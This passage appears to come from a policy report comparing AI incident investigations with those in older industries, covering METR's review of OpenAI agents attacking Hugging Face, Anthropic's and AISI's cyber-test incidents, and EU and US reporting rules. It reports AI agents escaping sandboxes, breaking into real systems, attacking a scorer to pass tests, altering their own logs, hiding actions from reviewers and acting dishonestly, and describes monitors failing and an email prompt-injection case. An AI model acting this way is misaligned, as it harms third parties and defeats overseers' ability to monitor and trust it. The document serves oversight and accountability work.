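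OpenAI also read several drafts of METR's report and drew on METR's findings in its own. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so it could not confirm or dispute what OpenAI wrote. Agreement between the two reports is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, as with NASA's two rocket reviews.

### How METR's account changed as OpenAI shared more

OpenAI had originally planned for a single visit of two days. What METR knew at the end of each visit depended heavily on what OpenAI had given it:

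| Visit | Evidence | What METR could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80 transcripts at first, then about 200 more; the full record of agents' messages arrived late on the last day | Too little to support confident conclusions |
| August 5–6 | The same transcripts, with more time and computing capacity | A better grasp of how agents reasoned, but strong signs that most of the relevant activity was missing |
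| August 15–16 | About 1,300 transcripts in all | A detailed order of events, and the discovery that agents had altered some of the records |

OpenAI had selected the early transcripts by searching for signs of steps in the break-in. That method was sensible for learning how the break-in happened, but poor for finding out how many agents took part or what else they were doing.

METR could test how much was missing from the transcripts because it also had the message board. It picked messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. It found the agents behind three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI later searched more carefully and found six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages, and the result suggested that the early transcripts held only about 30 percent of the activity.

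METR had already sent OpenAI a proposal for a more complete set of data on August 3, adding that the review could go ahead without it if the gaps were explained. OpenAI chose to go ahead, saying the data would take much longer to assemble. After seeing the 30 percent estimate, OpenAI invited METR back and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simpler rule meant to include every agent that had used the message board.

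METR then repeated the test with 100 random messages. It traced 93 to a specific action in an agent's transcript and attributed another six to agents whose transcripts it had. If it had held transcripts for the agents behind only 90 percent of the messages, it would have matched at least 99 of 100 messages about three times in 10,000. METR estimated that it had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95 percent of the message board's activity, but because of gaps in those transcripts it could see only a little over 90 percent of the activity.

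METR could estimate what was missing in a day or two, which is a better check on completeness than most available in older industries. The makers of heart leads had to follow patients for years to learn how many failed leads were never returned to them.

If METR had published after the second of its three visits, its report could have misled readers, who would not have known that agents had successfully altered records. METR would have warned them that the data were incomplete, but it couldn't have told them what was missing. OpenAI deserves credit for providing more data, since METR, unlike the NTSB, could only ask for it.

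### Where the two reports differ

OpenAI and METR agree about which models were responsible, roughly when the main events happened and that impossible tasks contributed, but they differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. The OpenAI technical report describes the attack mainly as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the test. METR concluded that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and attacked mostly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to reject answers obtained improperly.

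METR's explanation is more convincing because its reviewers traced how the attack grew out of the agents' earlier projects. OpenAI comes close to accepting it in its summary post, which reports that many agents were still working on Hugging Face days after they had the answers. The difference affects the remedy, because hiding the answers better would help against agents that are looking for answers but do little to stop agents that are trying to fool the scorer.

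The reports also seem to conflict over the altered records. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR found altered entries in at least 96 of the transcripts OpenAI gave it, or about 7 percent. OpenAI may have meant only that agents had not rewritten earlier entries, and METR saw no sign that any had managed to. But OpenAI's wording is broader, and someone who read only its report would think the records were unaltered.

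This disagreement matters because OpenAI's plan for preventing another incident depends on monitors that read such records. But METR described every alteration it found as an obvious small test, so the altered entries probably didn't change either account of the attack.

OpenAI's and METR's findings are closer on whether agents tried to deceive people. OpenAI found little evidence that agents had tried to mislead human reviewers. METR found a few cases in which agents disguised what they were doing on Hugging Face, and warned that its searches could have missed rarer, more serious cases.

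### What METR could not be sure of

The altered records create a problem that rocket and pipeline investigators don't have, because a failed part can't change the evidence. METR could not rule out subtler changes that its searches missed. OpenAI copied the message record on July 20, after agents had gained enough control to change or delete entries. METR thought it unlikely that they had done so, partly because every attempt it saw had failed, but its transcripts did not cover the last week.

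METR also relied on AI to read most of the evidence. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), far more than the three reviewers could read in six days. They gave the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The reviewers checked what they could by hand, but often had to trust the agents' analysis.

One AI analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR also found that the analysts tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about and to describe malicious actions too kindly. MacLean's experiments found a similar slant in human investigators, although the source was different.

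GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models under investigation, accounting for about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. METR acknowledged that the model might have deliberately misled it without METR noticing, though it saw no specific case of this. Using another developer's model would have reduced the risk, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system read its confidential records.

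The last limit is METR's dependence on good relationships with AI companies, which it disclosed in a footnote. METR wrote that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. These considerations influenced judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but METR stood by its substantive conclusions.

Like the pollution auditors in Gujarat, METR needed the goodwill of the companies it reviewed, but it took no fee and told its readers about the pressure. That admission makes METR more trustworthy than a reviewer who claims to feel no pressure, though readers still can't tell which passages it softened. Refusing payment is only a partial safeguard, because the forensic experts in Murrie's study slanted their scores despite a flat fee.

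### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 led Anthropic to look for similar incidents in its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began on July 23 and reviewed 141,006 past test runs. By the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. In each case the model's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic notified the organizations on July 27 and published its account on July 30.

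The two organizations Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed anything. Kaplow and Shavell's model predicts that a company will usually keep quiet when the chance of detection is this low. Anthropic may have thought that the news about OpenAI had made later exposure more likely, or that it would gain more from a reputation for openness than it would lose by disclosing. In part of the post, it compared itself favorably with OpenAI, pointing out that it had found its own incidents and that its models had not broken out of a sealed environment.

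The July account also included two judgments that suited the company. Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models' behavior, because the models had reason to think the systems they attacked were part of the exercise. It was also somewhat encouraged that its newest model stopped once it recognized that its target was real.

By September Anthropic had revised two parts of its earlier account of the incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, posted on August 31, identified two problems with the models' behavior in addition to the operational failure. On September 9 Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on their written reasoning. Its researchers had replayed parts of the incidents with stronger clues that the targets were real. Claude Mythos 5,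 the model in the most worrying case, generally kept going until the evidence was unambiguous. The newest model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it continued the attack in most replays.

In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic staff found a set of runs with internet access that their first search had missed. These runs contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass selected 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and Claude found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

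The original search covered only runs in which Anthropic believed the model could have reached the internet, where staff already suspected a problem. The prospect of an outside review exposed this gap before the reviewers started work, much as an inspection exposed one at BD.

Anthropic's first account favored the company, as several companies' accounts did in earlier cases. But Anthropic publicly corrected it within six weeks and explained what had been wrong with its reasoning, while Microsoft took about six months to correct its theory about the stolen key. Anthropic also said it had not found a single root cause for the models' behavior.

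METR agreed to investigate all four incidents on broader terms than it had at OpenAI. The first agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with METR. METR does not appear to have published the results yet.

Even when reviewers have wide access, the public may not see much. METR has done two other reviews at Anthropic. Neither concerned an incident, but they show how much the terms of a review can vary. The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied entirely on the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

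The second review, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), had much more access. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, so, as with the redacted Keystone analysis, readers know roughly what is missing but can't judge whether it supports the conclusions.

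### An accident in a government laboratory

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had its own incident that summer. On July 28, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine hacking test, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and disabled some of their safety filters. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that AISI reviewed 122 runs across seven models. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project.

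This time AISI ran the test and Anthropic built the model, so each could have blamed the other. AISI could have pointed to the model's behavior, and Anthropic could have pointed to the open internet connection and the missing safeguards.

AISI and Anthropic both published further accounts in October, and neither relied entirely on the easiest explanation. AISI examined why the model had pursued the attack and found, in replays of the scenario, that telling the model the target was a real, uninvolved person did not make an attack less likely. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) described the model's conduct as "a severe form of dishonesty," words a developer would be unlikely to choose if it mainly wanted to blame the test.

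Anthropic's criticism of its own model is good evidence because it runs against the company's interest. AISI's finding about the model is less surprising because it draws attention away from AISI's own choice to connect the test to the internet. The replay still gives AISI's explanation some support because it tested whether the model would have behaved differently with better information.

### Early evidence on whether developers learn

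OpenAI made expensive changes after the attack. It paused part of the training of its latest models and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Fortune (2026) reported that new monitoring would add an average of 20 percent to the computing cost of some training. Outside experts estimated that computing for the investigation alone had cost between $4 million and $15 million. Under the new rules, staff who receive the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

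It is hard to say how much of this came from the investigation. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically," although the incident had made them more urgent. Some were already in development. An investigation can still be useful if it speeds up a planned change, but the change is then weaker evidence that the company learned something new from the investigation.

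Anthropic has gone further in measuring results by building a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident and running several models through it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 percent of the time. AISI also found that newer Claude models attacked less often in its replays.

Some of the improvement in these results could come from models getting better at recognizing a test. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which it was, and AISI found that newer models more often remarked that they were being tested. The review of the Mythos 5 incident also can't explain all of the improvement, because Anthropic found that the faulty reasoning behind the incident had been becoming less common across its released models for some time.

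Anthropic's tests of its monitors give reason for caution about OpenAI's plans. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught the behavior. But a separate set, which read a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. OpenAI reported only that its monitors would have caught the Hugging Face attack. The two companies' monitors may differ, but OpenAI's result would be more reassuring if the company had also published the cases its monitors missed.

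Counting incidents won't settle the question for now. On October 9, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described a further group of less serious cases, some involving US government websites. Anthropic notified the agencies and briefed the White House, but did not name the organizations, partly at their request. It now plans to publish such reports regularly, so its incident count will probably rise even if its models are behaving better, as a device maker's reports do when it improves its complaint handling.

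## Rules and proposals for investigating AI incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves how thoroughly to investigate, what to publish and which outsiders to let in. Lawmakers have begun to limit that freedom, but most of the new rules only require a developer to report an incident, not to find out why it happened. A developer can meet a duty to report with a page of facts it already has, while a proper investigation may take months and embarrass its managers.

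### EU rules for products and for models

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for AI products in sensitive fields, which it calls high-risk systems, and for the general-purpose models on which many products run. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider of such a system must report a serious incident to national authorities within 15 days of learning about it. The limit is 10 days if somebody has died and two days if the incident has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure.

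After reporting, the provider must investigate "without delay," assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This precaution is sensible because retraining a faulty model may destroy the best evidence of what was wrong with it. But the article doesn't require the authorities to approve the change or accept the provider's findings. In that respect it is closer to the rules for medical devices than to those for rockets.

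Article 73 has little practical effect yet. The law firm Orrick reports in its *EU AI Act Update* (2026) that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved the obligations for many high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. Another law firm, Cuatrecasas, describes the delay in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* as covering part of the Act's Chapter III. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, but the rules that define a high-risk system are in the delayed part, so providers arguably have nothing to report until those rules apply. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, reads the law this way in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, which give December 2027 as the date for systems in listed fields such as employment, and August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

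Incidents like the attack on Hugging Face fall under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which covers the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on Article 73 expressly excludes them. Article 55 has applied since August 2025 and requires providers to track, document and report "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures," as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The article does not mention an investigation.

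That duty comes from the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it. Companies that sign must investigate the causes and effects of a serious incident. They have five days to send the Commission's AI Office a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach, covering basic facts such as the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. The root cause analysis can follow in updates every four weeks, and must appear in a final report within 60 days after the company has resolved the incident.

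Under the code, an incident is resolved once the company has adopted corrective measures, which it may do before it knows the root cause. The company therefore has some control over when its final deadline falls. The four-weekly updates make it harder to put off an explanation, but they need only include what the company has found so far.

The five-day limit also starts when the company learns that its model was involved. OpenAI linked its model to the Hugging Face incident on July 20, so it would have had until July 25 to report, even though staff had seen agents reaching the internet in late May. A developer that monitors its agents badly may therefore get more time to report.

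Under the code, a root cause analysis must describe what the model did, the inputs it received and any safeguards that failed. On a narrow reading, a company could explain only how its agents got out of the sandbox. But the code counts governance measures among the safeguards, so the AI Office could reasonably ask why staff let a suspicious test continue. An analysis that left this out would resemble the launch reports that identified only a broken part.

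The Act's definition of a serious incident also leaves a gap because it requires harm, such as a death, serious damage to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure. If staff catch an escaped agent before it causes harm, the code asks the company to report the near miss only as part of a pattern connected to a serious incident. Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Near misses are valuable because a company can learn from them without anyone being harmed. OpenAI had at least two warnings of this kind before July.

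Companies may not have been ready to follow the rules even for incidents that clearly qualify. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, looked for serious incident reporting frameworks at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI and found no information about any. The companies may still have had procedures. OpenAI told the institute that it had formal response plans, including protocols for AI safety incidents, with thresholds for escalating a problem. OpenAI's own account of July 2026 suggests that these plans did not work well.

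### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. The report must include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The law does not require a root cause analysis. The office will publish an anonymized summary each year from 2027, but the public can't request the individual reports.

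The definition is narrow. A loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if the behavior shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI found little evidence that its agents had tried to mislead human reviewers. OpenAI could therefore have argued that it had nothing to report to California.

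New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A short deadline helps officials respond, but after three days few companies will know much more than the proximate cause.

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. Auditors who look at a year's incidents together could notice a habit of shallow investigations, as GAO did with launch reports. But they may arrive months after an incident, when the developer has deleted the logs or replaced the model. The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat suggests that the results will depend on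 who chooses and pays the auditors, and on whether anyone checks their work.

| Regime | First report due | Root cause | Evidence | Outside access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 73, high-risk systems, from December 2027 | 2 to 15 days | Provider must investigate; no set standard for a root cause | Provider must inform authorities before changes that could affect later analysis | Authorities only | Not required |
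| EU Article 55, most capable models | "Without undue delay" | Not mentioned | Provider must track and document relevant information | Commission can request information and model access | Not required |
| EU code of practice, voluntary | 2 to 15 days | Required in the final report | Company keeps incident documentation for 5 years | No outside investigator required | Not required for incidents |
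| State laws | 15 days in California; 72 hours in New York | Not required in California or New York | No rule specific to incidents in California or New York | Yearly audits in Illinois from 2028 | Safety frameworks; anonymized incident summaries in California |
| Rockets | Immediate or 24-hour notice | Required | Company keeps records until the FAA releases them, except after some failed launches | FAA sees meetings and data | Short statements |
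| Pipelines | Generally 30 days | Duty to investigate; full analysis by order | Order can require laboratory tests of the pipe | Order can require an outside firm | Accident data and some PHMSA reports |
| Medical devices | 30 days, or 5 working days | Manufacturer must evaluate the cause | Complaint and investigation files | FDA inspectors | Individual reports in MAUDE |

As written, the code of practice is fairly close to the rocket rules, because it requires a root cause analysis and regular updates. The main difference is that the FAA can ground a rocket until it accepts the company's explanation, while an AI developer can keep using its model during the investigation unless the Commission steps in.

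### The Commission's inquiry and the research exemption

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, gain access to the models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). In October it disclosed that the AI Office had sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes this as the first test of the rules. The office sent the requests after judging the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes the Euronews report. The requests cover security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

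By early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission could open formal investigations that month, which could lead to fines of up to 3 percent of yearly sales. The requests are the nearest equivalent so far to the FAA telling a launch company to investigate further, although the Commission has not said which of the companies' findings it doubts.

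Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, report that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act excludes research, testing and development that a company carries out before it puts a model on the market. OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test, and the company never intended to release the research model behind most of the attack. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The agents reached real servers, but OpenAI hadn't planned to test them there, so it is unclear whether their escape turned the internal test into a real-world one.

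*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may cover models a company never releases. The Commission could more easily argue that the Act covers GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, although that model played only a small part in the attack. A ruling that the Act covers only released models would give developers an incentive to run their riskiest tests on models they hadn't yet released.

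The FAA made a similar distinction when it did not count SpaceX's 2019 test explosion as a mishap. That explosion was confined to the launchpad, but AI tests by more than one developer have reached other companies. According to Soares, Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test.

### What METR asked for

On July 28, 2026, METR published a proposal for how independent researchers could investigate misbehavior by AI agents (METR, *Updates*). METR wants developers to log such incidents systematically and outsiders to lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder's *METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior*, METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from four major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

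Under the proposal, investigators would first establish what happened: which models were involved, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether the agents deceived people or would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the root cause, mainly by asking whether particular training runs rewarded the behavior and whether the developer's planned fixes would address that.

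The second part needs much more access. Investigators would have to run the models themselves, interview staff and use AI to search the training data for similar incidents. For a deeper investigation, METR suggests ablation tests, in which researchers retrain the model without part of its training data and see whether the behavior changes. These tests would provide good evidence of a cause, but retraining a large model several times would be very expensive. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and suggests publishing a narrower one first so that the public gets the basic facts sooner.

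The day after publishing the proposal, METR reached an agreement with OpenAI that gave it roughly the first part but not the second. An outside review on the developer's terms can therefore provide useful information about what happened but still leave the developer to determine the root cause.

### Verification organizations and a federal investigator

A bipartisan bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would license independent verification organizations to judge whether a developer's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable limits. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) support the bill in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* because the public knows about the summer's hacking incidents only through the companies' own disclosures. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, which promotes independent verification, and Gillian Hadfield is a professor of AI governance at Johns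 Hopkins University.

The bill partly addresses that problem. Organizations with regular access to a developer might notice an incident it had not disclosed, but their main task would be to assess its safety framework rather than explain a particular failure. Freedman and Hadfield also hope that the bill will create a market for verification. If developers choose and pay their verifiers, the verifiers could face the same pressure to please their customers that Gujarat's auditors faced.

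Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI propose a federal body modeled on the NTSB. They argue, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the Hugging Face incident. The body could compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and bring in outside experts such as METR. To protect developers, it would open an investigation only after a defined trigger and limit it to that incident, and the law would shield some confidential information.

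This proposal does the most to separate the company from the findings. If it followed the NTSB's party system, OpenAI's engineers would have supplied and explained the records, and government staff would have written the analysis. Those staff could also have asked why people at OpenAI missed the warnings, a question METR's terms did not allow.

For now, members of Congress are questioning OpenAI by letter. Senator Josh Hawley sent the company 16 questions about the attack and its response, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Another letter, published by Capitol Releases, asked whether OpenAI had restricted the information available to METR and Redwood. OpenAI will write the answers itself, though they may still be useful.

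### Which records to keep

None of these investigators could do much without records. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose keeping three kinds:

- **Activity logs** record everything that went into and came out of the model and the software around it, including the user's request, web pages the agent read, its written reasoning and its actions.
- **System documentation** covers how the developer trained the model, what it changed in each version and the exact settings in use.
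- **Tool records** show which browsers, accounts and programs the agent could use, what it tried to do with them and what errors came back.

One example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot would follow them and reveal private information. The public accounts don't show whether the model mistook the instructions for its user's request or recognized them as foreign and obeyed anyway. Labeling outside text more clearly might fix the first problem, while the second might require changing how the company trains the model. The model's written reasoning might help investigators tell which happened, though it doesn't always accurately reflect how the model reached its decision.

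Ezell and colleagues propose putting the less sensitive material in the incident report and having the developer keep the rest for investigators who ask. It is hard to decide how long the developer should keep it. They found that Anthropic stored customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI let some approved customers have nothing stored. Privacy is a good reason for these limits, but incidents can go unnoticed for longer than 30 days. Anthropic discovered its January 2026 incident only in August, by searching records of its own tests. If a customer's agent had done the same thing, the ordinary logs might by then have been gone for six months.

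The EU code's five-year rule covers the documentation a company gathers about incidents, so it does not ensure that the company keeps every log it might later need. Ezell and colleagues suggest that companies store logs for a default period, extend it when someone suspects a problem, and store logs longer for riskier uses, such as agents that can spend a user's money.

### Objections

Ezell and colleagues warn that regulators may lack the technical expertise to investigate AI incidents. Freedman and Hadfield reply that the talent already exists at METR, other testing organizations, security companies and audit firms. Both may be right, since few of these experts work for governments. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million over six months, partly for investigating incidents, so money may not be its main constraint. But the same few organizations also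 test new models and review developers' risk reports, and they may not have enough staff for several investigations at once.

Trade secrets hinder publication more than investigation. The FAA and NTSB already see confidential designs, and a federal AI investigator could have similar access under legal protection. The public would still have to trust the findings without seeing the evidence. Ezell and colleagues suggest releasing part of the data or giving oversight bodies regular trend reports, which would help outsiders notice repeated failures without revealing any company's training methods.

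Outside access also creates a security risk, because investigators become another target for anyone who wants to steal a model. In August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys to publicly available models and, in a separate incident, systematically probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Having investigators work on the developer's premises, as METR did at OpenAI, reduces the risk. Developers already accept some of this risk when they expect to benefit. In October, for example, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses.

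The hardest objection to answer is that investigations and penalties will discourage disclosure. Anthropic searched for incidents, found some that the affected organizations it reached had not noticed, and told the public. It now faces a possible EU investigation. Under Kaplow and Shavell's model, a developer that expects a 10 percent chance of discovery and would pay the full 3 percent of sales for hiding an incident will report it only if reporting costs less than 0.3 percent of sales.

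The Commission has tried to reassure companies that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal notes that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. Ezell and colleagues add that uncertainty about liability can discourage companies from even documenting an incident. A regulator could reduce these fears by reserving the heaviest fines for concealment, but promising leniency for everything a company reports would weaken the incentive to prevent incidents.

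### How AI differs from rockets and pipelines

In most respects the older industries are a good guide. Like companies in those industries, AI developers have a stake in the findings, control most of the evidence and can stop investigating once they find a proximate cause. The records they first select can mislead outsiders, as returned heart leads did. The older industries are a less reliable guide to the evidence itself.

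A developer usually still has the model after an incident, unlike a company whose rocket was destroyed. It can repeat the incident many times and change one condition at a time, as AISI did when it told a model that its target was a real person. This makes the Gujarat remedy easier to apply. A regulator could give a second team the same model and starting conditions without showing it the developer's conclusions, then compare the results. That would avoid much of the problem with NASA's rocket reviews, where the reviewers had seen the companies' theories.

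A replay has limits, however. The model may behave better because it recognizes a test. Its answers vary from one run to the next, so a single replay proves little. Investigators also need the same model version, software and tools, and it would be hard to recreate hundreds of agents that exchanged messages for weeks. Even a perfect replay would not explain why staff ignored an alert, so investigators would still need interviews and internal messages, as they would at a pipeline company.

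Another difference is that pipeline investigators may have too little evidence, while AI investigators may have so much that they can't know what their search missed. Anthropic's widened search, for example, covered far more transcripts than people could read. METR's method of picking random messages and tracing them to their source helps, but it can only reveal gaps between two sets of surviving records.

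The AI system under investigation may also have changed the records. Article 73 restricts changes by the provider, which is the main concern for most products, but some of OpenAI's agents altered entries in their own transcripts. In October METR argued that developers should protect the tools that record agents' behavior as critical security infrastructure. Continuously copying logs to a system the agents can't reach would be a simple start. Investigators can trust flight recorders, the nearest equivalent in aviation, partly because airplanes don't try to alter their own records.

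Finally, investigators may need AI to read the evidence, and the best available model may come from the company under investigation or share the faults they are looking for. A rival's model would avoid the first problem but not necessarily the second, since developers train their models in similar ways. Investigators could test the model before relying on it, much as the drug company's quality manager slipped understrength samples into the laboratory. They could plant altered entries and disguised attacks in a set of transcripts and count how many the model reports. If it finds 95 of 100, they know roughly how often it misses problems of those kinds, but not how it would handle kinds they hadn't thought to plant.
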